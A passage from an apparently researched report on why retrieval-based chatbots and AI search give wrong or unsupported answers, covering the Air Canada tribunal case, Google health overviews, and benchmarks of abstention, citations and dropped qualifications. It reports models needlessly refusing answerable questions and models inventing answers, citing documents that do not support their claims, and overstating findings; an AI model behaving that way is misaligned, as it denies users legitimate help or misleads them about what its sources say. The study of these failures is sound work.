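This looks like unsupported generation, but the chatbot's design is not known, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. The conversation was 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the reply may have been fixed text written by an employee. If so, the case is not a RAG failure, although the customer would have seen the same reply.

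Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of C$1,630.36. An Air Canada agent said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the agent mentioned whether Moffatt could apply later. Moffatt applied on November 17, well within the 90 days, and tried for the next few months to get a partial refund. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the bereavement page.

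The tribunal treated the complaint as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

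Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on another page of the site. Any company whose chatbot links to its sources could make the same argument. Rivers rejected it because the airline had not explained why the page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A defense based on the airline's contract terms also failed, because Air Canada never supplied them.

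Rivers calculated that the two tickets would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate, including taxes and fees, and awarded Moffatt the C$650.88 difference from the price paid. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. Developers need this kind of figure for the loss from a wrong answer when deciding how strict a check should be. The award does not cover Moffatt's 15-month wait for a decision, and a wrong answer about a drug dose could do far more harm.

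Google also lost a case in June 2026, when a German court held it liable for false answers in AI Overviews (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which was describing the airline's own policy, Google's overviews summarize other people's pages.

### Liver blood tests

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews were giving misleading answers to health questions. When the newspaper looked at the answer to "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", it found a mass of numbers with little context and no allowance for the patient's nationality, sex, ethnicity or age, according to Tom's Guide's *We work to make broad improvements*.

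Health charities had been collecting such examples since early 2025. The Patient Information Forum wrote *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector* in May 2025 but did not release it to the public until January 2026. It includes an account by the British Liver Trust, a UK charity, which said the overview's ranges were accurate only for adult men. Three of the overview's references came from the US and one from India, where standards differ from those in the UK, and the charity said the figures could differ from the UK's by a factor of up to ten.

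The overview also did not explain what a result means. Some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so a reader with a normal result might skip a follow-up appointment. The charity said that 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver and may worry for no reason.

Google then removed the overviews for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests", according to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*. Overviews still appeared for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" (LFT means liver function test), and Google said it was reviewing these. In effect, Google had made its system abstain on two wordings of a question but not on others. The British Liver Trust (2026) welcomed the change but also warned that reworded questions could still produce an overview.

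Google would not comment on individual removals. It told The Independent and Tom's Guide that its clinicians had reviewed the Guardian's examples and found the information in many of them "not inaccurate" and supported by high-quality websites. It also told Tom's Guide that many of the examples were incomplete and so difficult to assess.

Google and the charity could both be right, because every number in an overview can match a cited page while a woman compares her result with a range for men. The published accounts don't compare the overview with the text of its sources, so it's unclear where the context was lost. If the sources gave separate ranges for men and women, the overview omitted a qualification. If they gave a single range, or no UK range, the evidence coverage was inadequate. In either case, the answer could pass a check of each number against its source.

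Another charity, the MS Society, found an overview that described primary progressive and secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as successive stages of the disease, although they are separate diagnoses. The charity answered that exact question on a web page, and the overview became correct. This suggests that the search had lacked a clear source. But the Patient Information Forum also says that identical searches rarely produce the same answer twice, so the correction may have been a coincidence.

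These cases show that such errors occur, but not how often. An error becomes public only if someone notices it and has a reason to complain. Moffatt noticed because Air Canada would not pay, and the liver charity noticed because it already knew the right answer. A patient who is wrongly reassured by a normal result may never find out, so some of the most harmful errors may be the least likely to become public. The charities warned of missed appointments, which are a plausible harm, but they didn't identify a patient who missed one because of an overview.

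Surveys of charities have a similar limitation. The British Liver Trust cites one in which 49% of the Patient Information Forum's members had seen inaccuracies or misinformation about their subject in AI Overviews. This figure counts members who had ever seen an error, so a charity that found one bad overview in a thousand would count the same as one that found five hundred. Estimating an error rate requires a sample of answers chosen regardless of whether anyone complained, as in the audits. In November 2026, Liver UK (2026), formerly the British Liver Trust, joined other charities in asking the UK government for safety standards for AI health information and for monitoring of its effects on patients.

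### Citations and trust

Citations are meant to help readers check an answer, but they may also make checking feel unnecessary. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and had each of them ask ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote answers of up to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see no citations, one or five, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Of the 197 people who saw citations, 87 got random ones, taken from the citations for earlier participants' questions.

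GPT-4 wrote its answers without the sources, so this was not a RAG system. The researchers found the "valid" citations afterward by searching the web for pages relevant to the answer, but they did not check that the pages supported it. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Trust was significantly higher in both groups with citations than in the group without, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with none, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones.

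The paper's abstract reports that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. Estimated trust was only 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. Given the group sizes, the standard error of that difference is about 0.1, so the true effect could easily be zero. The paper's only direct comparison is between answers without citations and answers whose random citations participants had looked at. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations and 7.55 with the random ones, and the difference was not significant.

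The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the estimates look more precise than they are. Someone who gives one answer a 9 will probably rate the next one highly too. If differences between people account for a third of the variation in ratings, the standard errors should be twice as large. The benefit of citations would then be barely significant, and the penalty for random ones would not be significant.

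That penalty is doubtful for another reason. Participants couldn't tell random citations from valid ones without hovering over them, and they did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. To lower the overall average by 0.27, the penalty on those answers would have to be about 2.7 points. But answers with random citations that participants checked averaged 7.55, so with valid citations they would have needed to score above 10, the top of the scale. Checking a random citation might have made participants distrust later answers, but ratings didn't change significantly after a check. At least part of the penalty is probably a chance difference between the groups.

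A much larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), provides better evidence about bad citations. A representative sample of 4,927 US adults saw answers from Google's AI Overviews to questions on topics such as gun control and how often adults need vaccines. Participants rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness. Reference links increased both their trust and their willingness to share the answer, and the increase was no smaller when the links were broken, invalid or hallucinated. The effect was stronger among people with less education.

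Both experiments assigned citations at random, so they can show that seeing citations caused the higher trust. But participants decided for themselves whether to check the citations. Ding and colleagues found that participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. The researchers had predicted this on the theory that people monitor what they don't trust. An odd answer may also have prompted both the check and the low rating, or the web address itself may have lowered the reader's trust. Men, liberals and people living in cities checked more often, so the checkers were not typical of the whole group.

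By contrast, Li and Aral found that people who trusted AI search more also clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results. Neither finding shows how checking sources affects trust. To measure that, an experimenter would have to assign some people to open the sources and others not to, then compare their ratings.

### How often readers open sources

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, only 42% of participants who saw citations ever hovered over one, and hovering showed them only the web address. People using a search engine at home may check citations less often than participants in a study of trust.

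Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* covers 900 US adults who let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. When they visited search pages with an AI Overview, they clicked on a source cited in the overview in about 1% of visits and on an ordinary search result in 8%. They clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They ended their browsing session in 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

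The 1% figure is approximate because the researchers did not see the pages that people had seen. They ran the same searches again in April and assumed that any overview they saw then had also appeared in March. They also recorded only the first three sources in each overview, so they would have missed clicks on any others. But if a link appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results, they counted any click on it as a click in the overview. Google has changed the model behind the overviews since then, and readers' habits may have changed too.

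The comparison with ordinary pages also can't prove that AI overviews reduce clicking, because Google shows overviews for different kinds of searches. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview*, adjusted for the length and wording of the search and for each person's habits, and the gap in clicking remained. Other differences between the searches could still explain part of it.

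Whether or not the overviews caused the low click rate, it means that most people who read a sentence citing the wrong page will not find out. At 1%, a thousand visits to pages with overviews lead to about ten clicks on a cited source. Some of the readers who click want more information and aren't checking the claim, and others open a source that happens to be correct.

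## Experiments that separate missing evidence from unsupported claims

An experimenter who chooses the passages can tell search failures from writing failures, which an outside auditor usually can't do. The experimenter checks whether the retrieved text was sufficient to answer the question and whether it supports what the model wrote. These two checks have four possible combinations of results, and the insurer's chatbot can produce any of them.

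| | The text supports the reply | The text does not support the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient text: the search returns the home-policy page | "You can cancel for a full refund if you have made no insurance claim." Repair: none. | "You have 30 days to cancel." Repair: better writing. |
| Insufficient text: the search returns only the cancellation form | "I found the cancellation form, but no refund rule." Repair: better search. Abstention was right. | "You have 30 days to cancel." Repair: abstention now, and better search. |

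A stronger model, clearer instructions or a verifier that removes the 30-day claim can improve the writing. But when the search has returned only the form, these changes can at most replace a guess with an abstention, and the customer still won't know whether she can have her money back. Better search helps only if the insurer has a page that states the rule.

The table classes retrieved text as either sufficient or insufficient, although it can answer one part of a question but not another. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) examines this case.

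### Sufficient context

The test for the table's rows comes from *Sufficient Context*, where Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient for a question if there is a plausible answer given the information in the text. Applying the test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a system can run it before writing anything. "Plausible" means only that the answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. Text can be sufficient even if it is wrong, as with the insurer's outdated page, which gives a definite answer of 14 days.

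Text is insufficient if it does not answer the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

The team then looked for a model that could apply the definition automatically. People labeled 115 pairs of questions and texts, and many of the texts were closely related to the question but lacked the answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93.0% of the labels with one worked example in its instructions and 87.0% without one. Checking whether the text contained the known correct answer matched 80.9% of the labels, but a live system doesn't have that answer. With only 115 pairs, Gemini's true accuracy with the worked example could be anywhere from about 87% to 96%.

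Joren and colleagues used this rater to sort questions from three public collections, then tested models on them. When models failed to answer correctly despite having sufficient text, they were more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain. With insufficient text, the strongest models still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly. Some of these were yes-or-no questions, which can be guessed correctly half the time. For others, the text supplied one fact the model lacked, and the rest came from its training. The models could answer many of them without any documents.

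Abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. A general search engine might want to keep those answers, but the insurer should not, because the customer can't check an answer that isn't on any of the insurer's pages.

To avoid losing correct answers, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was right. They fed both into a logistic regression, which turns several inputs into one probability, to predict whether the answer would be wrong. The system abstained when its score fell below a cut-off.

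On the HotpotQA collection, using the label together with confidence raised accuracy among answered questions by more than 10% for Gemma 2 27B and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at some answer rates, compared with using confidence alone. On Musique, a harder collection, the label gave no improvement for Gemma, which got only 18.4% of the questions right. Models retrained on examples with the answer "I don't know" still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

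### Newer models

The models in that study are now more than two years old. A more recent test, *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), asks 27 models questions about the video game Minecraft. The researchers let the models search only wiki pages from before April 2025, then asked 300 questions about features documented later. For models trained before those features appeared, neither the search results nor the training data contained the answer.

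Thakur and colleagues counted abstentions only on questions that the models should have declined. Retrieving passages once made the models significantly more likely to abstain in 38 of 40 configurations, where a configuration is a model with its extended reasoning on or off. Joren and colleagues reported that retrieval made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, went from abstaining on 84.1% of questions to 52%. The two results may not conflict, because the figures from Joren and colleagues appear to include questions that the retrieved text could answer, where fewer abstentions are an improvement.

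The models lost part of the gain when they could request up to two more rounds of retrieval. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). Onweller and colleagues similarly found that two research agents cited less accurately the more they searched. Larger models answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention.

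Thakur and colleagues also distinguished abstaining from falsely denying that something exists. Asked how many points of protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and gave 0 points. The armor exists and gives 4. An insurer's chatbot would make the same error if it found no refund page and told the customer that home policies have no refund. Counting such denials as abstentions changes the finding on release date but not the findings on retrieval.

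Models often answer without sufficient evidence even when told to abstain. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient text. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient text. All 12 were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the largest commercial models may do better.

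The same researchers built a program that judges whether the retrieved passages are sufficient to answer the question before the model writes. It checks whether the passages address every part of the question, whether any of them contains an answer, and whether a small language model that reads them together classifies them as sufficient. Given a sufficient text and an insufficient counterpart, the program scored the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a leading commercial model and 50% for guessing.

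One study found that poorly designed tests can make it look easy to judge whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. When the insufficient cases paired a passage with an unrelated question, counting the words shared by the question and the passage separated them from the sufficient cases 99.3% of the time. When people wrote unanswerable questions about the passage itself, this method was right only 57.3% of the time. A published accuracy for a sufficiency check therefore means little without a description of the insufficient cases.

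Telling a model to answer only from the supplied text can also make it abstain on questions it could otherwise answer. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model with this instruction and passages that were true but off-topic, and the model abstained in all 147 runs. With no passages and a different instruction, it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. The insurer wants the model to abstain in such cases, but a general assistant that did this would seem broken.

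Misleading text is harder to handle than missing evidence. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes an experiment in which a plausible wrong answer replaced the correct one in a passage, and abstention counted as the right response. By Joren's definition the altered text is sufficient, so a model that repeats it gives a supported but false answer. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, an explicit instruction to abstain worked well on small models when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. A model can hardly detect the error unless another passage or its training contradicts the false answer.

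Some models abstain too readily. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 declined 25.9% of questions for which it had enough information, compared with 12.0% for Qwen3-235B. Eight of the newest models differed even more on the multiple-choice science questions in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026). With the correct option available, abstention ranged from 0.0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63.0% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average. This suggests that a model's abstention rate may reflect its general caution more than whether an answer is available, although the experiment did not test retrieval.

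Models that read documents well don't always abstain when the answer is missing, either. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) scores the two abilities separately. Given about 128,000 tokens (word fragments) of text, DeepSeek-V3 answered 88.3% of questions about single documents correctly, but invented answers to 30.4% of questions about things that appeared nowhere in the collection. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 17 of 35 models invented answers to more than a quarter of such questions, even with the shortest text and the settings that suited them best. For most models, the rate rose as the text got longer.

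### Passages altered so that refusal is correct

A passage can also be made unfit for use without removing the answer. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with questions that leading models had answered correctly, then altered the material so that refusal became the right response. Because the models could answer the originals, a failure on the altered version is probably due to the alteration.

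The researchers wrote 176 recipes for alterations covering six kinds of flaw: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, a false premise, the wrong level of detail, and a request for an opinion that the facts can't settle. A contradiction recipe might put a promise of 14 days in one paragraph of the insurer's page and 30 days in another. Each kind of flaw had three strengths, and the mildest left the question answerable so that a model couldn't score well by refusing everything. Language models wrote and checked the altered versions, and an expert who reviewed a sample accepted 93.1% of those with one document and 88.3% of those with several.

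Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest refusal accuracy of more than 30 models when given a single document, at 73.0%. Its accuracy fell to 36.1% with several documents, where the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached only 47.4%.

These figures understate how often models decline when they should, because a refusal counted only if the model also named the right flaw. A chatbot that declines because information is "missing", when the page actually contradicts itself, still protects the customer from an unsupported answer. In the single-document test, GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it named the right flaw 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Some of those refusals may be defensible, since the questions contained a mild version of a flaw.

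Models that missed fewer refusals tended to make more needless ones (a correlation of −0.78). Extra reasoning raised Claude's refusal accuracy by less than one point. Training on pairs of better and worse responses improved refusal accuracy at every size of OLMo-2, a family of open models. The training method may therefore matter more than how long a model reasons. The researchers supplied the passages themselves, and the artificial flaws may be tidier than those in real search results.

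### Questions the documents cannot answer

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three complete commercial products in August 2026. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents, one collected for each of 1,000 short factual questions, and asked it every question three times. Eighteen of the documents turned out not to contain the answer, and the researchers kept those questions to test whether the products would decline to answer.

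| | OpenAI | Gemini | CustomGPT.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 98.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 94.8% | 96.8% | 86.6% |
| Abstention | 3.3% | 0.2% | 11.1% |
| Attempts to answer the 18 unanswerable questions | 22.2% | 98.1% | 16.7% |

All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, whose product is one of those ranked. They disclose this, and they released their logs and used three models from different companies as blind judges. Their product did not come first on their main score, which gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts four for a wrong one. They also disclose that they told the OpenAI and Gemini products to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but that this instruction never reached CustomGPT.ai, which probably put their product at a disadvantage. Still, the focus on abstention suits their product, which had the lowest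 overall accuracy of the three products.

The difference between Gemini and the other two products is too large to be chance, but the results don't support ranking OpenAI against CustomGPT.ai. The gap between them amounts to one question out of 18, and repeating a question adds little information because the products mostly behaved the same way each time.

Gemini attempted 53 of the unanswerable questions and got 33 right, presumably because the answers were in its training data. These questions made up 1.8% of the test, but the 20 wrong answers were more than a fifth of Gemini's total of about 90. The researchers expect worse results on private documents, because the answers are less likely to be in the training data, but they did not test this.

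CustomGPT.ai declined to answer 289 times when the collection contained the answer. In 258 of those cases its search had returned no citations, so they belong in the lower left cell of the table, where abstention is right but the search needs repair. Wrong answers are harder to classify. Nearly all of them, for both Gemini and CustomGPT.ai, came with retrieved sources, but the main analysis did not check whether those sources contained the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues checked this only in pilot runs, where the retrieved text contained the answer in a third of their product's failures.

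### Sound answers with incomplete citations

An answer in the upper left cell can still have bad citations. In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) separate this problem from a flawed answer, using the question of when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on March 28, 2004. If the model answers "1960", no combination of the documents supports it, and the researchers call this response failure. If the model gives the right date but cites only the report of the coup, they call it citation failure. A reader who doesn't know the capital can't verify that answer from the citation.

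The study measured citation failure alone by using questions with known answers and known supporting documents, and scoring citations only where the model had answered correctly. This also avoided the need for a verifier. When one document was enough, all but the smallest of the 18 models tested cited it almost every time. When the answer depended on several documents, every model missed some. GPT-5.2, the best, cited 87.0% of the necessary documents on Musique. Including its wrong answers would have lowered the figure to 80.2%, so a test that scores citations for all answers counts some answering errors as citation failures.

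The models tended to cite too few documents, usually the ones that stated the answer word for word. They often left out documents needed for an earlier step, such as the one naming the capital. A check that looks only for wrong citations would miss these omissions.

The researchers tried to fill the gaps with citations from a search engine and from the model's attention values, which indicate how strongly each passage influenced the text as the model wrote it. Combining these with the model's own citations improved the average result for all six models they tested. The search engine helped most with the earlier steps, because it could match documents to the question as well as to the answer.

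### Citations added after the fact

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the document supports the claim and influenced it. A model may instead answer from its training and then cite a matching document, as Agnoli and colleagues thought Gemini might do. If the insurer shortened its cancellation period from 14 days to 10 and updated its page, a model that relied on the page would change its answer, while one that relied on training might still answer 14 and cite the new page.

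The team tested one model, Command-R+, which Cohere had trained to write cited answers. They collected its answers to real search questions. The model answered "Carl Weathers" when asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, and cited two documents. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to the end of an unrelated passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and asked again with that passage among the documents. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage as well as the original two.

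The experiment used three kinds of altered documents and counted only the cases where the model repeated its original statement. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, 55% when the model had cited it for something else in the same answer, and 57% when the model had judged it relevant but had not cited it.

The paper's abstract presents the last figure as evidence that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is more than the experiment shows. The 57% is the share of planted phrases that received a citation. It doesn't measure how many citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful, and the two original citations for Carl Weathers may well have been faithful.

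A relevant document that ends with the right name might also have given the model some real evidence, so the researchers tested the model with the altered document alone. It reproduced its original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when given documents it had originally cited. Most altered documents therefore probably did not contain the claim, though the model's answers were unstable, since it usually failed to reproduce its statement even with documents it had originally cited. The experiment is good evidence that this model sometimes cited a document because it contained matching words. Van Dort and Heuss found a similar effect in a smaller model, but neither study covers current commercial models.

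### Tracing errors through several agents

A research agent often consists of several models that pass text to one another, so improving its writing could mean fixing any of them. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined three leading open-source systems. In the strongest, Nvidia's AI-Q, a planner outlines the report, searchers extract and summarize web pages, researchers write notes with citations, and an orchestrator writes the final report.

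GPT-5 mini compared each agent's sentences only with the material that agent had received. It checked for four kinds of mistake: the material did not support the sentence, the sentence relied on material that had no citation, the agent left out citations entirely, or the agent cited only some of the sources it needed. For each badly cited sentence in the final report, the program checked the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator had made a mistake, the program attributed the error to it and stopped. Otherwise, it moved back to whichever agent had supplied the material.

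| Part of AI-Q | Sampled outputs with a mistake | Share of final-report errors |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| Searcher, extracts | 3.8% | None |
| Planner | 22.0% | None |

The researcher made mistakes more than twice as often as the orchestrator but received far less of the blame, partly because much of what the researcher writes never reaches the report. The method also tends to assign less blame to earlier agents, because it works backward and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a refund deadline and the orchestrator repeats it without a citation, the method assigns all the blame to the orchestrator. The program's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences, so incorrect verdicts may also affect the results.

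About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were unsupported statements, and the rest were faulty citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a smaller model at every stage, 95% of the errors were unsupported statements, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it. MS-Agent, the third system, sometimes cited the internal numbers of its own notes instead of the sources, which a programmer could fix without changing the model.

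Hirsch and colleagues then tried two fixes on AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator the searchers' extracts in place of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of sentences supported by their citations by about 5 points, from 64.5% to just under 70%. The test used 50 questions, and each figure had a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so chance could account for those gains. The share of citations that supported their sentence also rose, from 87.6% to 94.1% with the extracts and to 91.0% with the instruction.

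## Why a supported answer can lack a qualification

An answer can drop a qualification in two ways, and a check that catches one may miss the other.

The model may omit a condition stated elsewhere in the source. For example, the insurer's chatbot might reply "You can cancel within 14 days for a full refund" and cite only the first sentence of the home-policy page, when the next sentence contains an exception.

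The model may also overstate a claim. Suppose a student asks what English test score she needs, and the source reads "most programmes require 6.5". If the model answers that she needs 6.5, it has left out "most", which was in the same sentence as the number.

### Omitted conditions

The cited span supports the whole refund reply, so a verifier that reads only that span should score the reply close to 1. Raising the support threshold from 0.85 to 0.95 won't reject the reply, and a threshold strict enough to do so would also reject almost every good answer.

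A support check tests whether the source backs each claim in the answer, but not whether the answer includes the source's conditions. Omitting a condition therefore carries no penalty and can even raise the score. If the refund promise scores 0.98 and the exception 0.90, an answer with both averages 0.94, while an answer with only the promise scores 0.98. A developer who tunes a chatbot for a higher average could end up with one that omits exceptions.

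Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well language models detect omissions in medical notes that AI "scribes" write from recorded consultations. In three earlier audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The team built 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a complete note and a copy with one error. Of the copies, 298 omitted a fact from the consultation and 202 added or altered information. The language models then compared the notes with the transcript.

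Across eight versions of the judge, the copy with an addition or alteration scored below the complete note 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. The copy with an omission scored below it 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem. When false alarms were limited to 10%, the best of the scoring judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that could be chance. Two judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts and were told to look for missing information as well flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

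These judges could not use extended reasoning. One based on Gemini did better, flagging about 20% of the notes with an omission and fewer than 4% of the complete ones. A consultation also contains far more facts than the insurer's page, so the task was harder than checking a short answer. The lead author works at Composo, which uses its own judge commercially. That judge did little better than guessing on omissions, so the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

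A verifier also can't find an exception that the search never returned. In worked examples from finance, healthcare and education, *CA-RAG* (2026) describes searches by relevance that repeatedly missed clauses that other clauses depend on, such as safeguards for sending data abroad. On the insurer's page, "This does not apply if a claim has been made" has no words in common with "Can I get my money back?", so a search could easily return the promise without the exception.

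### Overstated claims

If a source gives 6.5 as the required score for most programmes, a strict verifier should reject the answer "the score needed is 6.5", because a particular programme could require 7. But the answer and the source have the same number and subject, so a verifier that relies too heavily on similar wording may give the answer a high support score.

In a pilot study from November 2026, *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Vahid Mohammadi gave models reference material that sometimes answered only part of a question. He wrote five three-part questions about UK immigration, international education and software tools, and for each one he prepared six sets of material that answered one, two or all three parts, for 30 cases in total. Some of the material could lead to a wrong inference. For example, one set stated that a visa holder must pay a health surcharge and that family members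 have the same healthcare rights, but it didn't say what the surcharge pays for. A model could easily conclude that healthcare is free for the whole family.

Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, running each case five times. He then repeated the test with one added instruction to answer only from the material and point out any part of the question it did not address. Claude Haiku 4.5 also judged the answers, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, later judged them again.

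| | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, with instruction | Llama, no instruction | Llama, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts missing from the material that the model answered anyway (Haiku as judge) | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| The same, Sonnet as judge | 85% | 2% | 93% | 9% |
| Parts in the material that the model answered with an unsupported addition (Haiku as judge) | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
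| The same, Sonnet as judge | 56% | 17% | 41% | 19% |

The instruction nearly eliminated gap-filling, but it also led Llama to decline 7% of the parts it could have answered. The remaining additions were mostly overstatements, often because the model had reduced the material to a yes or no. For example, a model answered with an unqualified "No" when the material said that "many job sites prohibit bots". A model also answered that explicit consent was necessary when the material gave consent or a contract as examples of a lawful basis.

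The measured rate of these overstatements depends heavily on which model judges the answers. With the instruction in place, Sonnet flagged additions in 17% of Haiku's answers to question parts covered by the material, while Haiku flagged them in 2%. Both figures are uncertain, because when Mohammadi labeled 30 parts without seeing the verdicts, his labels matched Haiku's on 20 and Sonnet's on 22. On rereading, he decided that he had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases and that Haiku had missed three real overstatements.

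He also tried a common automatic metric, RAGAS faithfulness, which is the share of an answer's statements that the source supports. All 20 answers he tested scored below full marks, including five he considered clean, partly because the metric treats "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. Tuning a system to this metric would therefore penalize it for admitting that it lacks information.

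The pilot is small. One person wrote the cases, rules and labels, and both judges come from the same company as one of the models tested. The results are good evidence that an instruction can stop most gap-filling while overstatements remain, but the percentages may not apply to other questions or models.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines six existing datasets in which people had marked the unsupported words in 6,461 generated texts. GPT-5 mini, instructed to find such words, entirely missed 2,524 of the 10,066 marked passages. The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort these misses by cause. It attributed 64% to questionable human labels, 14% to overgeneralization (changing the strength, scope or certainty of what the source supports), 11% to unsupported details, and most of the rest to misattribution and subjective wording.

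Overgeneralization was the largest category of genuine misses, at about 350 passages. It may be harder to detect than other errors, or it may simply be common. Huang and Lane did not sort the passages that the detector caught, so the count can't show which explanation is right. No person checked GPT-5.4's categories, and some of the texts came from models that predate today's chatbots. The collection also can't measure omitted conditions well, since annotators could mark only words that were in the text.

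### Summaries of research

Research summaries are a useful test of whether models drop qualifications, because scientific findings usually come with limits on who was studied, for how long and with what certainty. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three changes: from a specific group to a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a finding to a recommendation.

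One source text concluded that weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, but omitted the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the duration.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% had a broad conclusion of this kind. In summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B, the share was between 46% and 93%, depending on the model and the instructions. The Claude models had the lowest shares, at 19% to 40%. Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request for a summary. The odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in expert-written summaries of 100 medical articles. The expert summaries did not differ significantly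 from the articles themselves.

Not every change they counted would mislead a reader. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat, which became "does not significantly increase" in the summary. The present tense suggests a general rule, but many readers wouldn't notice a difference. The high rates are better evidence that models habitually use general wording than that they distort most medical findings.

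The models in that study are now old. The closest newer test, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is narrower and measures only changes in how much certainty a sentence expresses. Models rewrote 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. GPT-5.4 mini then compared each rewrite with its original without being told which was which. In a check with 129 people, individuals often disagreed about which sentence was more certain, but GPT-5.4 mini matched the group's average view better than a typical person did.

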